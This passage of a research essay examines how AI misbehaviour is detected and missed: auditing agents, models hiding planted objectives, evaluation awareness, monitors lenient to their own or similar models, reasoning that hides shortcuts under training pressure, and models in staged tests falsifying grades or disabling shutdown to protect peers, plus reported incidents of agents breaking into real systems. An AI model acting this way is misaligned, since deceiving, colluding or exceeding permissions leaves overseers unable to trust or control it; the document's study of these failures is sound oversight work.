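Developers publish some of what these systems find in threat reports. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the operation into small tasks and told Claude that they were security professionals carrying out a test. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September, two months before it told the public. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024.

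Such reports show that usage records can reveal misuse that the press would probably never have connected to a particular model. In the data of Allmendinger and colleagues, 45% of incidents involving deliberate misuse had no named provider or deployer. But threat reports describe only successful detections, a weakness they share with the stories about software that spotted COVID-19 early. Forty disrupted networks could be most of those active on ChatGPT or a small fraction. Each developer also sees only its own service, and someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with the developer.

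### AI agents that audit other models

Usage records show what a model has already done. Developers test it in invented situations to find out what it might do in ones that have not yet arisen. People used to write these tests by hand, but AI agents now do much of this work.

Anthropic released one such system, Petri, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its employer". A language model called the auditor then invents a company, plays the employer and simulates the email and files that the tested model can use. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can go back and try another. A third model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, flattery and other concerning behaviour.

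In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 leading models. Several models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders, sometimes when there was none, as when an invented company discharged clean water into the sea. Nobody had deliberately built this behaviour into the models, so the trial did discover something new. But it could not show what share of the models' flaws Petri found, because nobody had a complete list of them.

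To compute recall, researchers need models with known flaws, so they train the flaws in. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the software that graded its answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They also trained it not to reveal that it aimed to exploit these errors. Four teams of people then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

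Bricken, Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise with AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). They also tested agents on other models with planted quirks. Bloom, a later Anthropic tool that writes and runs tests for a behaviour the user describes, was tested in a similar way.

| System | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating agent, single attempt | Find the hidden aim | 13% |
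| Investigating agent, many attempts combined | Find the hidden aim | 42% |
| Agent that holds many varied conversations | Find the planted quirk | 7 of 10 models |
| Agent that writes tests | Tell a model with a known quirk from a normal one | 88% |
| Bloom | Tell a model with a known quirk from a normal one | 9 of 10 quirks |

Only the first three rows measure something like recall. In the last two, the software was told which behaviour to test for, so the results measure how well it can confirm a suspicion. An auditor examining a new model doesn't start with that information. The result of seven out of ten also comes from a small sample, and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

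Repetition helped, but it raised the success rate only from 13% to 42%. If ten independent attempts each had a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. But someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and agents built on the same model tend to pursue the same wrong ideas.

*AuditBench* (Conmy, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly. The investigating agent did best with tools that use other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. This fits the earlier results, since an agent that tries many different prompts is less likely to get stuck on its first theory.

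### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

Conmy and colleagues found that the success of audits depended heavily on how they had planted the behaviour. Models trained on artificial documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it, and better training against confessing made the audits harder still. A recall figure therefore reflects how the flawed models were made as much as how good the auditor is. Natural flaws usually arise in other ways. For instance, a model may learn to cheat because cheating earned high scores during training.

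Natural flaws are likely to be harder to find than planted ones. Researchers plant behaviours they can describe in a sentence, and they build auditors with similar behaviours in mind, whereas a natural flaw may be one nobody has thought of. Planting also tends to leave traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) that training a model on a narrow subject changed its internal activity even when it processed unrelated text, and that an agent could use those changes to work out what the training had been about. Mixing in ordinary training data weakened the traces.

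Planted flaws are also usually common enough to show up in a test. A natural flaw might appear once in 10,000 conversations. An audit of 2,000 ordinary conversations would then have an 18% chance of encountering it, yet a model with 100 million daily conversations would show it 10,000 times a day. Auditing agents improve these odds by focusing on situations where trouble seems likely, but this helps only if the flaw appears in those situations.

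The auditor in such a test also knows that there is a flaw to find. An agent that always reports a flaw will look good on 56 flawed models even though it would be useless on a sound one. Researchers can check for this by including unaltered models and counting false alarms.

Planted-flaw tests could instead underestimate recall for some natural flaws. The models in AuditBench were trained to deny their behaviour, while a model with a natural flaw may admit it or display it openly. Such obvious flaws are the least worrying kind, however, because users and developers will probably notice them anyway.

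By combining audits with usage records, OpenAI found a flaw that had arisen naturally in training. In work published in December 2025, it took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. The replies showed that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for information, because errors in training had rewarded superficial use of the browser. Testers would have been unlikely to plant this minor deception.

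### When the model suspects a test

Realistic conversations also make the model less likely to detect that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to identify which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have become far more capable since then, so they are probably better at this now.

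A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for this effect in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model had voiced such suspicion in about 13% of transcripts from automated audits. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model's behaviour became somewhat worse in some tests, which shows that the original results had been slightly too favourable.

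A clean audit result can be much less informative if a flawed model recognises audits and behaves well in them. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw, and that an audit finds such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then reduces the chance of a flaw to about 5%. If a flawed model recognises half of all audits and behaves perfectly in those, the audit finds the flaw only 40% of the time, and a clean result leaves a 13% chance of a flaw. If the model recognises nine audits in ten, a clean result leaves a 19% chance, almost the same as before the audit.

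The developer can't measure this effect just by counting how often the model mentions a test, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. More realistic tests help. The second version of Petri, released in January 2026, checks whether the auditor's messages resemble real use. This removes clumsy clues, such as an employee who confesses to fraud in a first email, but the checker is also a language model and may miss clues that the tested model detects.

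A model that has learned to expect tests may make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test, which can do more direct damage. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

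### How long the 2026 incidents took to surface

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

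A delay of this length is ordinary for AI incidents. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and at least 485 days for another quarter. The AI Incident Database added one wrongful arrest based on facial recognition almost five years after it happened. These figures are probably too low, because they leave out incidents that are not yet in a database.

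Recent months will therefore look safer than they were. If harm continued at a constant rate, only about half of the incidents that began four months ago and will eventually be recorded would be on record today. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. A chart made at the start of July would probably have shown far fewer incidents that spring than a later chart would.

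Anthropic's disclosures had the same effect. The company had disclosed none of its four incidents by 29 July, and it had still not disclosed the last of them by the end of August. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had also entered a real company's systems during a test, and Google confirmed similar cases in September. The dates of these announcements are a poor guide to when the break-ins happened, though they make it look as if AI break-ins suddenly surged in late summer.

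AIM's record of the story was inaccurate even after it became public. An entry dated 14 September combined several escapes by OpenAI and Anthropic systems into a single incident and listed the country as Israel, perhaps because the article came from an Israeli news outlet. A researcher counting incidents by month or country would have placed these events in the wrong month and possibly the wrong country.

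Disclosure was faster when the affected organisation noticed the problem itself. In late October 2026, AI agents run by the safety-testing firm Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. Epoch published an account, and by mid-November the case was listed as number 1828 in the AI Incident Database. Victims that don't study AI, as Epoch does, may see only an unexplained intrusion and never learn that an AI agent was responsible.

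Better scanning software would do little to shorten most of these delays. AIM already processes news within four days of an event's appearance. Cutting that to zero would have saved at most 6% of the shortest possible delay in the Medicare case. Companies report fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compared with US securities filings. If the victim has not noticed an intrusion, the only early evidence may be in the developer's logs, and the developer usually decides when anyone else hears about it.

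## Conflicts of interest when AI monitors AI

Developers use their own AI systems to look for faults in their own models, and this can distort the results in two ways. The company may have reasons to want fewer alarms, and the monitor may be lenient towards systems that resemble it. Either problem can occur without the other.

### Who pays for an alarm

The argument about companies has three premises. The developer owns the monitor and the records it reads, so it decides what to look for. It sets the alert threshold. It also bears most of the consequences of an alarm, such as a delayed release or bad press, while much of the harm from a missed danger falls on other people. If all three are true, the developer will tend to set a higher threshold than the public would.

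Even when everyone at a developer is honest, its financial interest in acting on an alert can differ greatly from the public's. Suppose acting on a false alert delays a release at a cost of $20 million, and missing a real danger causes $1 billion of damage. Society benefits on average from acting if the alert has more than about a 2% chance of being real. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, acting benefits it only above about 17%. It would therefore lose money on average by acting on an alert with a 10% chance of being real, even though the public would want it to act.

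Few would dispute the first two premises, but the third is debatable. A company whose model caused a disaster could face lawsuits and lose its customers, so it might bear far more than a tenth of the damage. But it can't lose more than it owns, so its share of the damage shrinks as the disaster grows. Its financial incentive to catch a danger is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the largest dangers.

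In a small case of this kind, OpenAI released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter its users, then withdrew it within days. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because its automated tests looked good and users in a trial had liked it.

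### What drug companies report

Drug companies have long monitored the safety of their own products. American manufacturers have 15 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about any serious and unexpected side effect they learn of. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million such reports from 2004 to 2014. About 90% arrived on time, but reports were more likely to be late when the patient had died. There may be an innocent explanation, since deaths may take longer to investigate, but the FDA still heard late about some of the most serious cases. The figures leave out any side effects that companies never reported.

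The painkiller Vioxx shows how a company can find a danger and still respond slowly. In a trial that its manufacturer, Merck, sponsored and published in 2000, 0.4% of patients taking Vioxx had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older drug. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so its results could not rule this out. In September 2004, a Merck trial with a placebo group found that Vioxx about doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and the company withdrew the drug. Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005) estimated in *The Lancet* that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

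Merck found the danger in its own trials both times. The four-year delay came mostly from how people interpreted an ambiguous result, and Merck had a large financial interest in one interpretation. Evidence about AI models is often at least as ambiguous. A developer whose model breaks a rule in a test can usually argue that the test was unrealistic, and will sometimes be right.

Outsiders have more ways to check on a drug company than on an AI developer. Doctors and patients see side effects and can report them directly to the FDA, and Graham and colleagues used a health insurer's records. Nobody outside OpenAI has a comparable set of ChatGPT conversations. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. But a developer must first discover an incident and recognise it as critical, so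 the deadline does little when the developer's monitor misses one.

### Why developers say they should do it anyway

Developers reply that nobody else could monitor their models as effectively. They have the conversation logs, the training data and access to the model's internal workings. In the auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues, the only team that failed lacked the training data and access to the model's internal workings. Developers also have a commercial reason to find faults, because a model that cheats on its training tasks will probably also cheat on the coding work that customers pay for.

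They have disclosed many faults themselves, including several of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents. Some of the research below is unflattering to the company that supported it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which has two authors at Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave its own leak of confidential documents a risk score of zero out of ten. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), also from Anthropic, found that Claude Opus 4.8 was more considerate towards other Claude models than towards competitors' models.

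These disclosures are good evidence that developers can find serious faults and are sometimes willing to publish them. They are weak evidence of what share of faults becomes public, just as a list of detected outbreaks doesn't show how many were missed. The published faults may also be the ones that were easier to disclose. A research paper about an older model does its developer little harm, whereas disclosing a fault found the week before a launch could do a great deal. Better access doesn't guarantee thorough monitoring either. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents.

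The reply therefore supports having developers look for faults, but not letting them decide by themselves which alarms matter. Drug regulation separates these jobs to some extent. Manufacturers run most of the trials and collect most of the reports, but the FDA can draw its own conclusions from them.

### Governments that rely on the company they are watching

A government may use a developer's own model even when it wants to check that developer independently. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, for example, relies on OpenAI models, and many of its entries concern OpenAI. If those models were slightly more likely to discard stories about OpenAI, the public list would show fewer OpenAI incidents, and users couldn't see what was missing.

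Nobody has shown that this happens. OpenAI would take a considerable risk if it deliberately trained a model to hide bad news about the company, because a former employee or a simple comparison with other models could expose it. An accidental bias is more plausible. Developers train their models to be careful when discussing their own company and to avoid unsupported accusations, and a model trained this way might classify a vague report about its maker as irrelevant.

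Relying on a developer's model creates other problems even if the model is unbiased. The developer can change or retire the model, which may alter the number of incidents recorded from one month to the next. The developer may also be able to see what the government is searching for, unless the contract prevents this or the government runs the model on its own computers. An agency that uses the model for daily work also has a reason to avoid disputes with the developer.

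Governments could use a competitor's model instead. That removes the most obvious conflict, although a competitor may have an interest in finding too many faults. A competitor's model is also less helpful if models from different companies make the same mistakes, as much of the research on AI judges suggests they do.

### Judges that favour their own answers

Developers often use one language model to judge another's work, and the two may be versions of the same system. If the judge gives undeserved credit to its own work or to similar work, it will miss more faults in the systems it checks most often.

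*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which nine AI judges graded 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

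The bias extended beyond model families. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges.

An AI judge can favor models similar to itself because they make the same mistakes, even if it has no preference for them. If the judge's own answer to a question is wrong, it will mark that answer correct whenever another model gives it, so models that share many of its mistakes will score too high. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge with the wrong answer marks the correct one as wrong. A monitor weaker than the model it checks may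 therefore miss faults and raise false alarms about good work.

Other experiments have looked for a preference beyond shared mistakes, with mixed results.

- In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges ranked the same answer. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias.
- *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text. All of them favoured their own output, by widely varying amounts, and models in the Qwen family usually favoured each other.
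- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised its own family's win rate by 3.8 points relative to other judges, and a Llama judge by 2.6. A Qwen judge lowered its family's by 2.8.
- Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models make selections instead of writing text. When the judges didn't know whose selections they were rating, the preference disappeared.

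The medical and selection experiments appear to disagree about whether hiding the author helps, probably because a written answer still carries its author's style and way of reasoning without the name, while a selection has no style. Familiar wording may not fully explain the bias, though. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that were about equally predictable to the judge. Some bias remained on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias), but almost none on health questions (1.03).

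*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) objects that many experiments on whether AI judges favour their own answers lack a fair comparison. A judge that got a hard question wrong is likely to prefer wrong answers from any model, including itself. To isolate favouritism, researchers should measure how much more often the judge picks its own wrong answer than an equally wrong answer from a similar model. This is a good objection to the claim that judges favour themselves, but it is less reassuring to someone who relies on the judge, because a fault it overlooks goes unreported whether the cause is favouritism or lack of ability.

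### Monitoring its own work in the same conversation

Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed only where it appeared, which avoided the problem of comparing different answers. In one version, a model read a piece of code or a computer action in a fresh conversation and rated its risk or correctness. In the other, the model rated the action in the same conversation where it had just produced it. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

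Models often rated code more favourably when it appeared in their own replies than when they saw it in a fresh conversation. The area under the ROC curve for telling working code from broken code was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the models rated the code in their next reply, and 0.89 when they rated it within the same reply. In one security test, the monitor was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files when it rated the code in the same conversation. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently help.

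Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. By contrast, Chae and colleagues found that labels alone raised scores for "self" and lowered them for "other". The tasks were very different, so labels may matter more when there is no correct answer to check against.

Developers could easily overlook this bias because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was much weaker or absent on such examples. A monitor could therefore do well in testing but worse in use, when it rates what it has just done. The bias isn't evidence of loyalty to other AIs, since the same model rated the same action more strictly in a fresh conversation.

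### More capable models make more similar mistakes

A developer could use a different company's model as the monitor, but the joint-miss formula shows that this helps only to the extent that the two models make different errors. Several studies have measured how much errors differ between models.

Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another set, with 349 models and more possible answers to each question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

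Measuring this properly requires an adjustment for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%. They match on 82% by chance alone. Goel and colleagues start from a standard measure that removes this expected overlap:

similarity = (observed match − expected match) / (1 − expected match)

If the two models match on 94% of questions, the similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.67, and both are wrong on 7% of questions instead of 1%. For two equally accurate models, the similarity equals the correlation in the joint-miss formula. Goel and colleagues refine the measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

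Goel and colleagues applied the refined measure to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. They found this worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI monitors as models improve and their faults become harder for humans to see. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that connects the two problems. In the audit, judges were more likely to approve wrong work when their behaviour depended more closely on that of the model they were judging.

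Newer tests have also found large overlaps, though their size varies.

| Test | Measured overlap |
|---|---|
| Colombian law, 15 models | Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |
| Forecasting, 3 models | Average error correlation of 0.77 |
| Everyday calculations, 5 models | Correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 |

In the legal test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of all 15 models was less accurate than the best single model, answering 84.3% of questions correctly compared with 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of questions, but that answer often lost the vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting study, puts the usual correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), which tested the calculations, concludes more hopefully that models fail differently enough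 for a combination to be useful. At a correlation of 0.38, a second model would catch many of the first one's misses.

Part of the rise in measured error overlap with capability may come from faulty tests. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.5% of the questions in one of the most widely used sets contain errors. If the answer key is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. Faulty questions could account for at most about a sixth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60%, but well over half for a model that scores 90%. Measured overlap would then rise with accuracy even if the models' real blind spots did not overlap more. Goel and colleagues found that harder questions mostly did not explain the trend, but that result doesn't rule out wrong answers in the key.

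The experiments also used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Those models made the same mistakes in chemistry, but nobody knows whether two of the strongest models of 2026 would overlook the same deceptive behaviour. Overlap seems more likely than not, because developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods. Before an agency treats agreement between two companies' models as confirmation, it should have evidence that the models fail differently on the risks it cares about.

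### 241 models, one answer

AI models agree closely about the dangers of AI. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered, and also requested a likely range, a main cause and a short explanation.

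| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The models' answers also agreed on the cause. Loss of control over AI accounted for 88% of answers, competitive pressure between companies or countries for 10%, and misuse by people for almost none.

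More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model costing $0.03 per million input tokens (pieces of text) to 13.2% for one costing $16. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but did not give higher estimates. Reasoning for longer hardly changed the central estimate, though at the maximum setting it raised the top of the models' likely range by 2.7 points. Chinese models gave slightly higher estimates than American ones.

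Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models' training data probably included the published survey and many articles about it, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Developers also shape how their models discuss AI risk. Agreement among the answers that the risk is about 10% is therefore probably weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 independent experts would be.

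Adding more models helps little when their errors are highly correlated. If n equally good forecasters have errors with a correlation of ρ, then by a standard formula their average is about as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With the correlation of 0.77 from *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 241 models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. This result is only illustrative, because the correlation comes from three other models and different questions. By the same formula, the 1,321 researchers in the human survey are equivalent to only about ten independent forecasters if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, and about three if it is 0.3.

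The models' spread is narrow partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes random variation, but took only one answer from each researcher. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation would be roughly six points, still about a quarter of the researchers'.

The estimates give no clear evidence that models understate the danger from AI. The models' median estimate is twice the researchers', although their mean is lower because hardly any model gives a very high estimate. The greater concern is that AI companies could influence a government's assessment of them. If the government used models to estimate AI risk, the companies could shift the apparent consensus from 10% to 5%, even by accident, by changing how they train their models to discuss the subject.

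### Training away a warning sign

Developers can also damage their own monitoring through training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can check this text for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

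During the run, the use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. A monitor that counted such words would have shown a large improvement. But features of the answers that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The maximum recall of a monitor that relied only on open admissions would have fallen from about 89% to 64%.

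The accident happened in a small run that was not part of any model Google released, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 hides its shortcuts. But the penalty is very probably why the model in that run stopped mentioning them. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to Google's report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had deliberately produced a similar result in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they heavily penalised a model for writing about its intention to cheat, it kept cheating but wrote about it less.

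Google gives the accident as a reason for not penalising what models write in their reasoning. This policy is sensible, but a developer that follows it gives up some benefits. The reasoning may contain embarrassing statements that customers or journalists could see, and a penalty would easily remove many of them. It would also make the company's own measure of cheating look better. A company could therefore weaken its monitor while everyone involved believed they were making the model safer.

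Even without such a penalty, some models can control what their reasoning reveals. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

### Would a monitor protect another AI?

Shared mistakes and lenient ratings are failures to recognise a danger. More alarmingly, a monitor might recognise a danger in another AI and deliberately withhold the alert. Some experiments have come close to showing this.

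*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. In some scenarios, the model had to grade another model's poor work, knowing that a low grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. It knew about their past dealings but had no instruction to protect the other model. All eight models sometimes acted to prevent a shutdown, for instance by introducing errors into their reports or disabling the shutdown process. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions, and models protected cooperative peers more than uncooperative ones.

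The researchers suggested that the models had either a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The first now looks more likely, because when other researchers replaced the AI colleague with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade, the four models they tested protected the human about as often as they protected the AI. Models that shield whomever they grade are still bad monitors, even if they have no special loyalty to other AIs.

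Cassel and colleagues found that some models, but not all, favoured their own family. They measured how often five models comforted, helped or made sacrifices for another model. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for their own families, while Grok 4.3 did less for other Grok models. Averaged over the experiments, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Comforting another model is also very different from covering up for it, and Cassel and colleagues state that nobody has established a link between such consideration and collusion in current models.

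In an experiment closer to auditing, they asked models to design studies that might distress another model, and some added protections nobody had requested. Claude gave the tested model a way to leave in 29% of the studies that involved an impossible task. An auditor that did this could lose evidence if the tested model left before showing its flaw. But the models showed no sign of covert sabotage when they made these changes, and they added protections in only 3% of the studies meant to measure cheating.

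In a 2026 case outside the laboratory, OpenAI agents helped each other attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR attributed this partly to "a general inclination to help their peers". However, the agents were working on tasks, not monitoring each other.

People who think the danger already exists can point out that all eight models in the grading experiments protected another model, and that many monitors work by grading. They can add that a successful cover-up would produce no alert, so the absence of known cases proves little. Sceptics can answer that the scenarios were artificial and made the consequences for the other model unusually obvious, whereas a monitor in ordinary use often reads thousands of logs without information about what will happen to the model that produced them.

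On this evidence, models have been found to be lenient towards their own recent work and to protect other models in staged scenarios. Deliberate collusion by a monitor in real use is still conjecture, but it deserves attention because it would be much harder to detect than shared mistakes. Two models with the same blind spot will usually both fail on test cases that contain it, so an evaluator can measure the problem. A colluding monitor could pass every such test and stay silent only in the cases where its silence mattered.

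## How to audit what a detection system misses

Studying a detection system's alerts alone cannot show how many risks it missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this for any filter. An auditor who reads every item the filter kept and none that it rejected would have the same evidence whether all the rejected items were harmless or all were real risks. The auditor therefore needs other evidence, such as the rejected items, a second detector, invented test cases or a list of events that someone else compiled.

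### Sampling rejected items

The most direct method is to read a random sample of what the system rejected. Suppose a news scanner rejects 34,000 articles in two weeks, about as many as the Robert Koch Institute's larger board added to its usual one. An auditor reads 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no real signals. If 1% of the rejected articles were real signals, a sample of 300 would include none only about 5% of the time. The auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejected articles, or 340, are missed signals. A shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three, puts the upper limit at about 3/n when n checks find no misses.

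That limit is almost useless because if the scanner found 20 signals, its recall could still be as low as 20 out of 360, or 6%. Webber (2012) warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that recall can misleadingly appear perfect when a small sample contains no relevant documents.

The same 300 checks are much more informative when relevant items are common. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor checks 300 of the rejected sentences and finds none relevant, which limits the misses to 853. Of 500 kept sentences, 100 are relevant, so the filter kept at least 4,983 relevant ones. Recall is therefore at least 85%. One relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on misses to 1,287 and lowered the minimum recall to about 79%.

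To conclude that the news scanner missed at most five signals, the auditor would have to read about 13,400 of the 34,000 articles and find no signals in them. (The rule of three gives about 20,000, which is too high because it ignores how much of the pool the auditor has read.) At a minute per article, that would take about six weeks full-time. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that no other way of choosing articles can greatly reduce this number unless the auditor assumes something about where the misses are.

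Auditors often have a good idea of where to look for missed signals. Suppose the scanner missed 20 signals, and 15 of them are among the 1,000 articles that scored just below the alert threshold. A random sample of 300 articles from the whole pool would have only a 16% chance of including any missed signal. A random sample of 300 from those 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one, and would include four or five on average.

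Targeted sampling is therefore much better for finding misses, but it can't put an upper limit on how many there are among the 33,000 articles it leaves out. Articles just below the threshold are also ones the scanner nearly caught, but a report of an entirely new danger may have scored close to zero. The auditor should choose some articles by criteria unrelated to the score, such as deaths without a named disease, and keep part of the budget for a random sample of everything else. The auditor should then estimate the number of misses in each group separately. If the auditor reads 200 of the 1,000 articles near the threshold and finds three signals, the whole group probably contains about 15.

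Reviewers can also make mistakes when they read the sample. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of claims made for software that searches legal documents, compares some reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Reviewers who know that the system rejected an item may be inclined to agree. An auditor can prevent this by mixing in items that the system kept and hiding its decisions from the reviewers. The auditor can also use these added items to measure how often reviewers recognise a real signal. If they recognise only 80%, the limit in the news example rises from 340 to 425.

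An operator who uses missed items to repair the filter needs a fresh sample to test the repair. The old sample will make the new filter look better than it is, because the operator designed it to catch those items.

Some signals are recognisable only in hindsight, so operators should keep rejected items for a year or two where privacy rules allow. After an outbreak or an AI incident, an auditor can search these items for early reports of it. For each report found, the auditor should also check whether the system detected the same event through another article, since such a miss matters much less.

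### Comparing two detectors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for detection systems. Suppose detector A finds 40 events and detector B finds 30, of which 20 are the same. B found half of A's events, so its recall is probably about half, and its 30 events imply a total of about 60. Together the detectors found 50 different events, which leaves ten that neither found. In general:

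estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

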